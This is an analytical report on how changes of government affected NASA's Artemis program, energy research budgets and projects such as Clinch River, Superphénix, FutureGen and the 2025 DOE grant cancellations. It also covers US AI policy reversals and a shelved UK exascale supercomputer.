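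The Artemis III landing date still slipped, first to 2025, then to 2026, and by the end of 2024 to mid-2027, according to IFLScience's *Artemis III Has Already Been Pushed Back to Late 2027*. The landing was delayed by more than two years during a four-year term in which nobody redirected the program.

The 2024 date was never realistic. NASA described it in 2020 as more than four years earlier than its previous plans, so the agency had been aiming for about 2028 before Trump intervened. Congress then provided only part of the money requested for the lander. GAO warned in 2021 and 2023 that NASA expected SpaceX to develop its lander much faster than other spaceflight programs had developed simpler vehicles. There were also technical problems. NASA (2024) revised its mission dates in December 2024 when it presented the results of an investigation into Orion's heat shield.

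The 2028 target therefore returns NASA to roughly its pre-2019 schedule, although it is four years later than the 2024 promise. Using the 2024 date as the counterfactual would wrongly attribute those four years to the program's later managers, when the delay resulted from the promise.

### What happened to NASA after January 2025

Trump's second administration tried to shrink NASA. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the agency's funding from about $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion and canceled 19 of its 36 major projects (those costing more than $250 million each). Congress kept funding close to the 2025 level. The 2027 request again proposed large cuts, 23% overall and 46% for science, but the Senate subcommittee responsible for NASA proposed $24.9 billion (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

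Congress protected NASA's funding better than its staff. More than 4,000 of the agency's civil servants, or nearly 22%, had left by January 2026, mostly through early retirement, buyouts and an offer of paid leave before resignation. A government-wide order to reduce staff caused the losses, but the budget request made them worse. NASA officials said the requested budget would have cut staff by 32%, and GAO links the losses at the centers that run most of the projects to the proposed cancellations. The White House wanted to cancel six of the nine major science projects managed by Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which lost 34% of its staff. People may leave an agency because of a budget request even if Congress later rejects it.

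By mid-2026, 25 of the 36 projects had reported effects from the staff losses. In most of these, the remaining staff took over the work. The SLS program lost almost 20% of its civil servants and Orion about 10%, although officials said they had kept the losses from affecting Artemis II. DAVINCI, a planned mission to Venus, lost managers and engineers it couldn't replace that year and scaled back risk-reduction work to meet its design deadlines.

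Yet the added delays over the year came to only two months. An experimental supersonic aircraft flew a month late because of software updates and extra ground tests. An Earth-observing satellite, a joint project with India, launched a month late after a different Indian mission failed. Neither cause was related to the staff cuts. A third project, a space probe, launched three months early, so the portfolio gained a month overall.

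### What the two months leave out

The delay figure covers only the 18 projects with formal baselines. The other half of the portfolio, which includes DAVINCI and most early-stage projects, has no official schedule against which to measure delays. Losing staff could do the most long-term damage at that early stage.

Even among the 18, a project can fall badly behind without adding to the total. GAO listed ten projects as having no change in cost or schedule. One of them was canceled, NASA had paused or halted two, and two had schedules under review. Three of these cases show how large the gap can be:

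| Project | What had happened | Delay counted |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Moon lander | Key tests more than a year late | 0 |
| Gateway | Likely to miss its launch date by more than 6 months | 0 |
| A new launch tower for an upgraded SLS | Expected delivery 4–8 months later than planned | 0 |

Counting these would raise the total from two months to about two years. They count as zero because the baselines included spare time that the lander and tower had not yet used up, and because NASA had not revised the Gateway's schedule before pausing it. Technical problems caused much of the delay, including SpaceX's loss of several Starship vehicles in tests and corrosion in the Gateway's living quarters. The larger total better measures how far the portfolio had fallen behind, but not the harm done by the change of government.

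Cancellations don't count as delays either. During the audit, NASA canceled one major project and paused or stopped work on seven others, including Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring Martian rocks to Earth.

The audit was also early, since most of its cost and schedule data date from January 2026, the month the last departing staff left. NASA officials said the full effect had not yet appeared. Such effects have been slow to appear at the agency before. Staff shortages helped delay Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, by a year and added about $132 million to its cost. They also contributed to a delay of at least three years for VERITAS, another Venus mission, which drew on the same staff as Psyche.

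NASA started hiring again in early 2026. New staff may limit the damage from the staff cuts, but they can't immediately replace engineers with decades of experience. The next few audits will be a better test of whether the cuts slowed NASA down.

### The 2026 redesign and the 2028 date

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing NASA to prioritize a crewed Moon landing in 2028. On February 27, 2026, NASA announced a new sequence of missions. Artemis III, previously planned as the first landing, will now stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practice docking Orion with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. Artemis IV is scheduled to make the first landing in early 2028, and Artemis V the second late that year.

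NASA also dropped plans for a more powerful upper stage for SLS, stopped building the launch tower for it and paused the Gateway. The three projects had baseline costs of $4.9 billion, $1.9 billion and $5.3 billion, or $12.1 billion in total. Much of that was still unspent, so the total isn't comparable with the $9.1 billion NASA had spent on Constellation. NASA plans to fly the Gateway's power and propulsion unit, which was about 90% assembled, to Mars on a nuclear-powered spacecraft. The tower was about 80% built, and NASA had not decided what to do with it.

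The redesign shows that a program can change direction this sharply without a change of government. It came within one term, under the president whose first administration had started both Artemis and the Gateway. NASA had practical reasons for it: to launch SLS more often, reduce the risk of the first landing and stop paying for late projects. Still, the redesign can't be fully separated from the change of government. It came 13 months after Trump returned to office, about as long as Obama took to cancel Constellation, and a different president might have kept the Gateway. But the projects it ended were already in trouble, so another administration would have faced much the same choice.

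The new schedule is tight. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reported in September that Artemis III was about three months behind and that NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman considered a launch in summer 2027 the "best-case scenario." As of May, SpaceX had not yet shown that it could transfer fuel between spacecraft in orbit, which its lander must do to reach the Moon. Blue Origin's rocket exploded that month during a launch pad test. In October NASA still planned to land in 2028 but would wait for tests before choosing a lander, according to *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026).

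*Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026) contains a speech in which Isaacman said that China could land astronauts within three years. He blamed the closeness of the race on decades of decisions, "some imposed upon us and others of our own making." He has also promised a US landing before Trump's term ends in January 2029. If Artemis IV slips by a year, the next president will take office before the landing and could change the plan again.

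## Energy research: budget data from many countries and the record of US projects

Energy research is easier to study than NASA's Moon program, which has no close counterpart in another democracy. Many rich countries fund energy research, report their spending to the International Energy Agency (IEA) and change governments at different times. Politicians have also stopped, restarted or tried to stop many large energy projects.

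### Do new governments make energy budgets less predictable?

Baccini and Urpelainen (2012), in *Legislative fractionalization and partisan shifts to the left increase the volatility*, used spending data from IEA members for 1981–2007. They built a statistical model that closely predicts each country's spending on research into new energy technologies, and measured volatility as the gap between actual and predicted spending. If the model predicts $500 million, budgets of $400 million and $600 million count as equally volatile. A budget that shrinks as the model predicts doesn't count as volatile.

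Volatility rose when governments shifted to the left, but not when they shifted to the right. Nuclear power may explain part of the difference. In 2001 it received 42% of public energy research money in a group of major economies, according to UC Berkeley's *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation* (2022), and left-wing parties have more often opposed it. This explanation is a guess, and Baccini and Urpelainen's results don't depend on it.

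Volatility was also higher in countries whose legislatures were split among many parties. This seems to conflict with Tsebelis's argument that policy becomes more stable as more players have to agree. Perhaps the argument applies better to laws, which stay in force until changed, than to research budgets, which a coalition has to renegotiate every year.

The United States was unusually stable, which Baccini and Urpelainen say goes against conventional wisdom. US energy research spending rose from $2.5 billion in 1975 to $7.8 billion in 1982, then fell to about $3 billion by the mid-1980s. The study's data start in 1981, so they miss most of the rise but include the fall. A fall that steep is compatible with low volatility if the model predicted it or if two calm decades outweighed it. The data also end before the 2009 stimulus and the events of 2025, so they cannot show whether the United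 States is still stable.

Liang and Fiorino (2013), in *The Implications of Policy Stability for Renewable Energy Innovation*, compared US federal research spending with patent applications in solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal and bioenergy from 1974 to 2009. Higher funding and more stable funding were both associated with more patents, but stability mattered more over longer periods. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Short-Circuiting*, they measured stability by how far each year's funding departed from a moving average. It reports that an extra $1 million was associated with about 0.1% more patents, and each year of long-term stability with over 20% more.

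The 20% figure is too large to take at face value. The period contains one big boom, after the 1973 oil embargo, and one big bust, starting around the time Ronald Reagan took office. Oil prices also fell in the 1980s, and cheap oil discourages private inventors regardless of government spending. Liang and Fiorino controlled for electricity costs and other policies, but controls can only do so much with data from one country and one large cycle.

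Elections may not be the main influence on these budgets. The 2022 study that UC Berkeley describes found that energy research funding in seven major economies grew by 84% between 2001 and 2018. Growth in clean energy funding was most closely associated with competition from China and with Mission Innovation, an agreement among governments to raise such spending. The researchers did not test changes of government, so their result shows only that other influences are strong.

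### Results arrive after the president has left

Popp (2015), in *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, estimated how long public money takes to produce results. He counted the papers that scientists in IEA countries published on four energy technologies and related each year's count to the research budgets of that year and the years before it:

papers in year t = β₀ × budget(t) + β₁ × budget(t − 1) + … + controls

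Each β is the number of extra papers a dollar produces after a given number of years, and their sum is the full effect. The controls include energy policies and fixed differences between countries and between years.

Excitement about solar power could raise both the solar budget and journal editors' interest in solar papers. Popp therefore also ran his analysis using only the part of each year's budget change that he could predict from outside influences, such as tax revenue, spending on related technologies and the political leaning of the government. This approach assumes that a shift in party control affects budgets but has no direct effect on what journals publish.

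| Technology | Years until the full effect on papers | Extra papers per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Biofuels | 10 | Slightly over 2 |
| Energy efficiency | 10 | Just under 0.2 |
| Wind | 7 | About 1 |
| Solar | 6 | About 2 |

The lags differ in how the papers are spread over time, as well as in length. Most of the extra wind papers appeared within three years, while biofuel funding was still producing papers in years nine and ten. The figure for efficiency may be low only because Popp's keyword search missed many papers in a scattered field.

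Papers are still a long way from a working technology, so Popp also traced which of them US patents cited. Patents cited fewer than 10% of them. For papers published from 2000 on, the chance that a patent would cite work funded in a given year was small for about six years, peaked 10–12 years after the funding and leveled off after almost 18. Part of this delay was the time the patent office took to grant a patent, about five years. Applications began about a year after the funding and continued for 13 years.

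These lags are much longer than a four-year term. The first budget that a president inaugurated in January 2025 could prepare from start to finish covers the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Patent citations to the research it funds would peak between late 2036 and 2038, after two or three more presidential elections.

If a new president cut solar research by $50 million a year for four years and a successor restored the money, Popp's estimate implies that about 400 papers would be lost over a decade, many of them during the successor's term. This assumes that a cut removes as many papers as an equal increase adds, which Popp didn't test. A cut could remove more if it breaks up a laboratory, or fewer if another funder steps in.

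Popp tested sudden increases and found that countries got no fewer papers per dollar in years when they at least doubled their budget for a technology. His results don't support the idea that booms are wasted, though the papers may have been slightly worse. In every field but solar, a 10% increase in papers was associated with almost 2% fewer citations per paper. These results don't contradict Liang and Fiorino, who criticize the whole cycle of boom and bust.

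### Ten decisions about five programs

Budget totals can't show what happened to any one machine or agency. The table below lists some of the best-known cases in energy research and shows whether each decision followed a change of government.

| Year | Decision | New government? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Jimmy Carter tries to cancel the Clinch River reactor | Yes | Congress keeps paying for it |
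| 1981 | Reagan revives it | Yes | Crews start clearing the site in 1982 |
| 1983 | Congress ends its funding | No | The project closes |
| 1997 | French prime minister Lionel Jospin closes the Superphénix reactor | Yes | It never runs again |
| 1998 | Congress takes the US out of ITER, a fusion project | No | The other partners design a smaller machine |
| 2003 | George W. Bush takes the US back in | Two years into his term | The US signs the construction agreement in 2006 |
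| 2008 | Bush's Energy Department cancels FutureGen, a clean coal plant | No | The project stalls |
| 2009 | Barack Obama's Energy Department revives it | Yes | A new design replaces the old one in 2010 |
| 2015 | The same administration ends its funding | No | The project closes |
| 2017 | Donald Trump proposes to abolish ARPA-E, a research agency | Yes | Congress raises its budget |

Every decision that stopped one of these US programs came from Congress or from an administration well into its time in office. New presidents tried to stop programs in 1977 and 2017 and failed both times. This pattern fits the prediction that Congress protects programs from new presidents, but five programs that became famous partly because people fought over them can't establish a typical cancellation rate.

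### Two breeder reactors

A breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. In the early 1970s US officials expected uranium to become scarce and planned a demonstration breeder on the Clinch River in Tennessee. The project's estimated cost rose from about $700 million in 1972 to almost $2 billion in 1976, before Carter took office.

Carter objected that plutonium can also go into bombs, and in April 1977 he announced that he would defer the project indefinitely. Congress, where his own party had large majorities, kept funding it even after he vetoed a bill because of it. Carter held up licensing, so nobody had broken ground when he left office. Reagan backed the reactor, but its cost estimate had passed $3 billion, and in October 1983 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding. The government had spent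 more than $1.5 billion by then.

Carter's opposition delayed the reactor by about four years, but it probably didn't delay the technology. Uranium had become cheap, and US utilities had stopped ordering even ordinary reactors. Countries that pressed on didn't get much further. Germany finished a breeder at Kalkar in the mid-1980s and never switched it on, and Britain closed its prototype in 1994. Russia still runs breeders, but no country has built a commercial fleet.

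France went further with breeder reactors than any other Western country. Superphénix, a full-size breeder near Lyon, started supplying electricity in 1986. It stood idle for more than half of the next 11 years, mainly because of licensing and legal disputes but also because of sodium leaks and other faults. In 1996 the national audit office put its total cost, including dismantling, at 60 billion francs, or about €9 billion.

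The Socialists won the parliamentary election of June 1997 and governed with the Greens, who wanted Superphénix closed. Jospin announced the closure within three weeks of taking office. Carter had failed to cancel a US breeder reactor in four years. Tsebelis's theory predicts this difference when a prime minister leads a majority in parliament.

By closing Superphénix, France gave up experience that it had already paid for, since the reactor had just had its best year and its operators had fuel for several more. But the reactor had been out of service since December 1996, and a court had annulled its license in February 1997. France kept a smaller breeder running until 2009 and planned a successor called ASTRID, which it shelved in 2019, in the middle of a presidential term, largely because uranium was still plentiful. If commercial breeders were still that far off in 2019, Jospin probably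 didn't delay them by much.

### FutureGen

George W. Bush announced FutureGen in 2003 as a $1 billion coal plant that would capture its carbon dioxide and store it underground. In January 2008, six weeks after the companies involved chose a site in Mattoon, Illinois, his own Energy Department pulled out. The department said it did so because the estimated cost had almost doubled to $1.8 billion. Government auditors later pointed out that it had compared a figure in 2004 dollars with one that included future inflation. Adjusted for inflation, the increase was about 40%.

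The Obama administration revived the project in 2009 with $1 billion of stimulus money. A year later it dropped the plan for a new plant and chose to refit an old one in Meredosia, Illinois, using a different method of capturing the gas. The stimulus law required the department to spend the money by September 30, 2015. Permits, lawsuits and a lack of private finance left too little time to meet that deadline, and the department ended the project in February 2015 after spending about $200 million.

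A change of government revived FutureGen, but neither decision to stop it came after a change of government. Bush's Energy Department canceled a project that Bush himself had announced, and Obama's stopped the version it had revived because time ran out. The first plant, due to open around 2012, might not have worked. Southern Company built a coal plant in Kemper County, Mississippi, that relied on a similar process of turning coal into gas, and abandoned that process in 2017 after costs had passed $7 billion. Carbon capture also went ahead without FutureGen, as a Canadian utility began capturing carbon at a coal plant in Saskatchewan in 2014.

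### ITER and ARPA-E

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners, including the European Union and China, are building in southern France. The United States helped design it from the 1980s. Republicans won Congress in 1994, while Bill Clinton was president, and cut the US fusion budget by about a third. In 1998, with Clinton still in office, Congress ordered the country out of the project, which was estimated to cost about $10 billion.

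The remaining partners finished a design in 2001 that cost about half as much. The United States rejoined under Bush in 2003, after an absence of about four years that may have helped by forcing the partners to find a cheaper design. Politics still interfered after the return, as when Congress provided less than $11 million of the $160 million that the White House had requested for ITER for fiscal year 2008. Construction problems have been far more serious. ITER was supposed to produce its first plasma in 2016, but in 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034, mostly because of defective parts, the pandemic and a more cautious assembly plan.

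ARPA-E pays for early, risky energy research that companies won't fund. Congress created it in 2007, and it made its first awards in 2009 with stimulus money. Trump proposed closing it in his first full budget request, for fiscal year 2018. Congress instead raised its budget from $306 million to about $353 million.

In 2017 the Energy Department withheld $91 million of ARPA-E's money because it expected the agency to close. GAO ruled that this broke the law on withholding funds, and the department then released the money. Popp's lags suggest that any effect on patents would show up mainly between 2027 and 2029, so nobody can rule one out yet. Trump's second administration has not proposed closing ARPA-E again, but it asked for $200 million for the agency in fiscal year 2026, a cut of more than half.

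### The awards that the Energy Department ended in 2025

In 2025 the new administration ended awards that the Energy Department had already signed, instead of trying to persuade Congress to close programs. On May 30 it terminated 24 awards worth $3.7 billion, mostly for large industrial demonstration projects. On October 2 it announced 321 more. The year's total was 345 awards worth over $11 billion, according to *What's Next for Canceled DOE Funds* (2025), an analysis by the energy policy nonprofit EFI Foundation. The department had already legally committed $8.8 billion of that.

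EFI Foundation's *Unpacking DOE's October Award Cancellations* (2025) calculates that five projects made up almost half the value of the awards cancelled in October. Of the 321 awards, 165 were due to finish in 2025 anyway, so for many of them the cancellation probably came too late to change much.

The department said the projects it canceled in October were a poor use of public money, but its lawyers later gave a different reason in court. FactCheck.org's *Wright's Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from the court filing. The department reviewed about 2,300 grants, marked 624 for termination and sent the list to the White House budget office. In October it sent termination notices for 284 of them. All but one, which was in Canada, were in states that had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in 2024 and had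 two senators aligned with the Democrats. The other 340 were in states that had voted for Trump, and the department had not terminated any of these by mid-May 2026.

According to the filing, the White House budget office chose the grants for the October notices "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state." Energy Secretary Chris Wright maintains that politics played no part in the reviews and that the order of the announcements was a matter of timing. A department spokesperson said officials had since reviewed the grants again and taken final action, but did not say whether any grants in Republican states had ended.

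Court rulings have favored the recipients but cover very little of the money. On January 12, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Daly (2026), *Court says Trump admin illegally blocked billions in clean energy grants*). His order restored seven awards worth $27.6 million, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. In June he restored 11 more, worth $82.1 million, for a second group of plaintiffs (DiGangi (2026), *Judge overturns DOE's cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*). The restored awards total about 1.5% of the $7.6 billion that the department said it was saving.

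In a broader case, an appeals court ruled in August that agencies may not freeze whole grant programs at once, but that courts in such a case can't order them to pay (Guillén 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). Energy researchers, like the medical researchers who lost their NIH grants, can therefore win in court and still not get the money in time.

Most of the projects that the Department of Energy canceled are neither funded nor formally ended. Energy Central's *Most of the projects DOE canceled are still in limbo* (2026) summarizes a report by former department employees, which found that the department had announced $12.5 billion in cancellations but formally withdrawn the funds from only 30 projects.

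Sublime Systems, a start-up that makes cement without burning fossil fuel in a kiln, lost an $87 million award in the May 2025 round. It paused its planned factory in Holyoke, Massachusetts, and later laid off about two-thirds of its staff, according to *Six Months Later* (2026), an account by the environmental campaign group NRDC. A court victory wouldn't bring those people back. It is impossible to say how much time the technology has lost, because a first factory of this kind could have run late or failed even with the grant.

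Some projects have stalled without being cancelled. The department has been funding regional hydrogen hubs, which are clusters of plants that make and use hydrogen, and Congress did not cut their funding in the 2026 budget. Yet McCarthy (2026) reports in *What Happened to Pennsylvania's Hydrogen Hubs?* that the future of the state's projects was uncertain in October 2026, although Trump won Pennsylvania and leaders of both parties had backed the projects.

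### Staff, reorganization and budgets

Between mid-January and early June 2025 the Energy Department lost 21% of its staff, mostly to the government's offer of paid leave before resignation (Wu and Smith (2026), *One Year into the Trump Administration*). The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which Joe Biden's administration had set up to manage the largest projects, lost 84%. The nuclear office lost almost a third, even though nuclear power is one of the new administration's priorities. Part of that loss reversed an earlier inflow of staff who had moved there before the inauguration because they expected it to be safer.

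The department couldn't control who accepted the offer. By a later count, it had lost more than 2,700 employees, over a third of whom had skills needed to make and manage awards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026). About half of the field lawyers who handled contracts had also left, and in September 2025 the department offered up to $50 million for outside lawyers.

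In November 2025 the department also dissolved its main clean energy offices and spread their programs over new divisions. It created one office for AI and quantum computing and another for fusion, giving fusion a more prominent place than it had inside the Office of Science. The reorganization could speed up fusion and slow down other fields, but it is too early to judge either effect from the new office structure alone.

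The slowdown in new awards may matter more than the cancellations. EFI Foundation (2026) counted only 11 new calls for proposals in 2025 and the fewest new awards in recent history from the department's science and energy innovation offices. Most of those awards came from calls the Biden administration had issued. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis of stalled programs found that, a year after the inauguration, $25.8 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law still had no recipients, more than twice the value of the canceled awards. A lack of appropriations therefore does not explain the slowdown.

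Congress resisted the requested cuts to the energy budget, as it did for other sciences. The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the department's 2026 budget.

| Fiscal year 2026 | White House request | Enacted, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole department | 7.0% cut | 1.4% cut |
| Solar | Nothing | 31% cut |
| Wind | Nothing | 27% cut |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | Nothing | 6% cut |

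The first row hides much of what happened because it includes the department's large and growing budget for maintaining the country's nuclear weapons. Congress did partly follow the president's priorities. It raised funding for geothermal research by 27% and moved $5.16 billion of unspent infrastructure money, including more than $1 billion from projects that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Of the $5.16 billion, $3.1 billion went to a program for demonstrating advanced reactors, which began in 2020 under Trump and continued under Biden.

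Even enacted figures may not match what the department spends. A report accompanying the spending law divides the money among technologies, and agencies have traditionally followed that report. In fiscal year 2025, the department went against its instructions and moved more than $1 billion away from programs such as wind, solar and vehicles.

The White House has requested a 10% cut to non-defense spending for fiscal year 2027, which would also cover civilian energy research, though for now the stopgap keeps funding for that research near its 2026 level.

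### Wasted money or overdue endings

A government deciding whether to stop a project should compare only the remaining cost with the value of finishing, because the money already spent is gone either way. Sunk costs such as Clinch River's $1.5 billion, Superphénix's 60 billion francs and the money spent on awards canceled in 2025 therefore don't by themselves show that political turnover is wasteful. Ending Clinch River in 1983 saved money, because completing it would have cost at least another $1.5 billion for a reactor that nobody needed. The waste came in the previous six years, when Congress kept funding the project after a new president had tried to stop it.

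The opposite view is that new governments are useful because they aren't attached to their predecessors' mistakes, and the record gives this some support. Clinch River, Superphénix and FutureGen were all late, over budget or both before anyone canceled them, so ending them mostly brought forward a failure that was already likely. Constellation, NASA's canceled Moon program, was similar. However, new governments weren't especially good at spotting such projects. Reagan revived Clinch River and Obama revived FutureGen, and both then failed.

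The October 2025 cancellations are a poor example of cutting weak projects, even by the Energy Department's own account. Its reviewers had marked 624 grants as not worth continuing, but the government ended only 284 of them and left the other 340 running for at least seven months because of how their states had voted. If the reviewers were wrong, the government ended as many as 284 good projects.

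That selection rule happens to help researchers, because canceled projects are usually worse than surviving ones, which makes the two hard to compare. Here the same reviewers rejected both groups, and only geography decided which grants ended. Comparing the later papers, patents and working plants of the 284 with those of the 340 would give a far cleaner estimate of the effect of cancellation than any of the cases above.

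The comparison wouldn't be perfect. The 340 recipients may have hired less because they knew they could be next, which would make the cancellations look less harmful than they were. States that vote Democratic may also be more willing to replace lost federal money, and judges have restored some of the grants. Popp's estimates suggest that researchers would have to wait until the early 2030s for most of the papers, and longer for the patents.

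## Documentary record: what changes of government did to AI policy

Companies pay for nearly all the work on the most capable AI models, so a new US president has no AI equivalent of the Orion capsule to cancel. But a president can change the rules those companies work under, the countries they may sell chips to and the public computers that universities use. The table lists 13 such policies and what the next government did with each.

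| Policy | Began | What the next government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI research plan | October 2016 | Trump updated it in 2019, and Biden did in 2023 | Kept |
| Entry ban on citizens of several mostly Muslim countries | January 2017 | Biden ended it on January 20, 2021 | Revoked |
| Limits on chip technology for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC | 2019–2020 | Biden extended them | Kept |
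| Order creating the American AI Initiative | February 2019 | Biden left it in force | Kept |
| Order on the government's own use of AI | December 2020 | Biden built on it | Kept |
| CHIPS and Science Act | August 2022 | Trump changed the terms of some grants | Amended |
| Controls on AI chip exports to China | October 2022 | Trump kept them, then allowed some sales | Amended |
| Order limiting US investment in Chinese technology | August 2023 | Trump kept it, and Congress wrote similar limits into law in December 2025 | Kept |
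| Biden's order on AI safety | October 2023 | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | Revoked |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Trump's Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 | Amended |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | January 2024 | Trump continued it | Kept |
| Rule on worldwide chip exports | January 2025 | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 | Revoked |
| Order on AI data centers | January 2025 | Trump replaced it in July 2025 | Revoked |

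The Trump administration inherited little AI policy in 2017. Obama's main contribution was the research plan, which set priorities but provided no money. Trump then left the post of White House science director empty for almost two years. During that time, Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading models.

### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

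Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including who held the finished model and the results of safety tests. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute's May 2024 analysis, *Technology Policy*, noted that no existing model crossed the threshold. The order did not require approval to train or release a model, and the Commerce Department never finished the detailed reporting rule it proposed in September 2024.

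Trump's revocation of the order was the most visible reversal in AI policy, but it probably had little effect on the pace of AI development, because companies had barely begun to comply with the requirements it removed. Parts of the order were also meant to speed up research. It told agencies to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas, and it set up the National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives academics access to computers and data and continued after the revocation.

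The AI Safety Institute, a small government office that tests models, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to examine their models before and after release. It had no power to block a release, so it could have delayed one only if a company chose to wait for its results. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus toward national security and foreign models, but it continued testing with both companies.

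### Chips for China and the rest of the world

Export controls are more likely to affect pace, because they bind every seller at once. Trump's first administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in 2020, according to the think tank Brookings. In October 2022 Biden widened the policy to cover advanced AI chips for any Chinese buyer. His officials relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Trump's officials had already used it against Huawei.

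Trump's second administration kept the export controls on AI chips but changed several times how strictly it applied them. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. By August the administration was allowing the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the government.

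The policy tightened again on November 19, 2026. Since then, companies have needed a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). These reversals may well have changed the pace of Chinese labs, but they all happened within one presidential term.

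The change of government ended the rule on worldwide AI chip exports. Biden's Commerce Department issued the rule a week before leaving office. It would have let 18 close allies buy AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. Trump's officials announced its end two days before companies had to comply, so it could only have affected plans. Its main effect would have been to change where large data centers were built, because the caps would have steered them away from places such as the Persian Gulf.

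### Subsidies, visas, data centers and state laws

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. *What a Second Trump Term Means for AI Policy*, a newsletter article by Friedland from November 21, 2024, describes the Biden administration hurrying to sign contracts after the election, including $6.6 billion for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and $1.5 billion for GlobalFoundries. In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to scrap the law, but Congress instead raised a related tax credit from 25% to 35%. The administration then converted $8.9 billion in support for Intel, most of it unpaid CHIPS grants, into a stake of about 10% in the company.

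The Biden administration's last weeks were a small test of whether an outgoing government can bind its successor. Officials signed contracts, issued the worldwide export rule and published an order on data centers. The big factory subsidy contracts mostly survived, but the rule and the order were gone before August. However, the subsidies were mainly meant to change where companies make chips, and new factories take years to build, so they can have had little effect on the pace of AI so far.

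Visa policy has swung more than any other policy covered here. Trump suspended new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use, in June 2020, and Biden let the suspension lapse in March 2021. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers abroad. A large AI company can avoid the fee by hiring the same engineer in London or Toronto, which changes where the work happens more than how fast it goes. A university or start-up usually doesn't have that option. Immigration policy also limits what the subsidies can achieve. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites an estimate that carrying out the CHIPS Act will take 300,000 more engineers by 2030 than US universities will produce.

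The change from Biden to Trump only partly reversed federal policy on data centers. Biden's order of January 14, 2025, offered federal land for AI data centers and required developers to add clean power. Trump's replacement order dropped the clean power requirement but kept the offer of land and promised faster permits. Both presidents wanted more data centers sooner. If either order affects pace, it will be by shortening the wait for a site and an electricity connection.

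State AI laws have not yet been through a change of government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed a new AI law in July 2026.

No one appears to have estimated how any of these 13 policies affected pace the way Furman and colleagues did for the stem cell rule. That would be hard to do because almost every large AI developer faced the same federal rules at the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group.

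### Do orders fall while statutes last?

Friedland and Brookings both warned that Biden's AI policy was vulnerable because it relied on executive orders, and the next president did revoke its central order. But three of the table's five presidential orders specifically about AI or technology survived the next change of government. That share is not far from the 75% of all orders that, according to Lowande and Poznansky, later presidents never revoked, though five cases are too few to calculate a rate.

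Bipartisan support is a better explanation than legal form for which orders survived. The surviving orders promoted AI, set terms for the government's own use of it, or restricted China, and both parties favored all three aims. The 2023 safety order had become a partisan issue by the 2024 election, and the Republican platform promised to repeal it.

Both statutes in the record have lasted. Congress wrote the American AI Initiative into law in January 2021 as part of a defense bill, overriding a veto that Trump had cast for unrelated reasons. The CHIPS Act is also still in force. But Congress mostly passes AI laws that both parties support, so these policies might have survived even as executive orders. The Intel deal also shows that an administration can change a policy substantially without changing the text of the law.

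Revoking an order also doesn't undo what agencies have already done. By April 2024, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the White House had announced that agencies had finished every action due within 180 days of Biden's order. Trump told officials to review those actions, but anyone could still use the reports and standards that agencies had published.

### The British supercomputer

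The clearest case of a change of government delaying an AI-related project is British, though the size of the delay is disputed. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. It would have been 50 times faster than any computer then in the UK, and the university expected to start installing the first phase in 2025, according to *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023) from EPCC, the university's supercomputing center.

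Labour won the general election of July 2024. Within a month it had shelved £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of public computers for AI, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The university had already spent £31 million on a building to house the supercomputer. The Herald reported that another £300 million for the AI Research Resource went ahead as planned because the government had already distributed it.

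Labour ministers denied that they had cut anything. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place," because nobody could show him a document from his department confirming the money (Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024)). The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year, but one year's underspend could not have paid for a machine that takes several years to build and run. It was also unclear whether the previous government had fully committed to the project, because UKRI, the main public funder of British research, had made it subject to approval of a full business case (*Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*).

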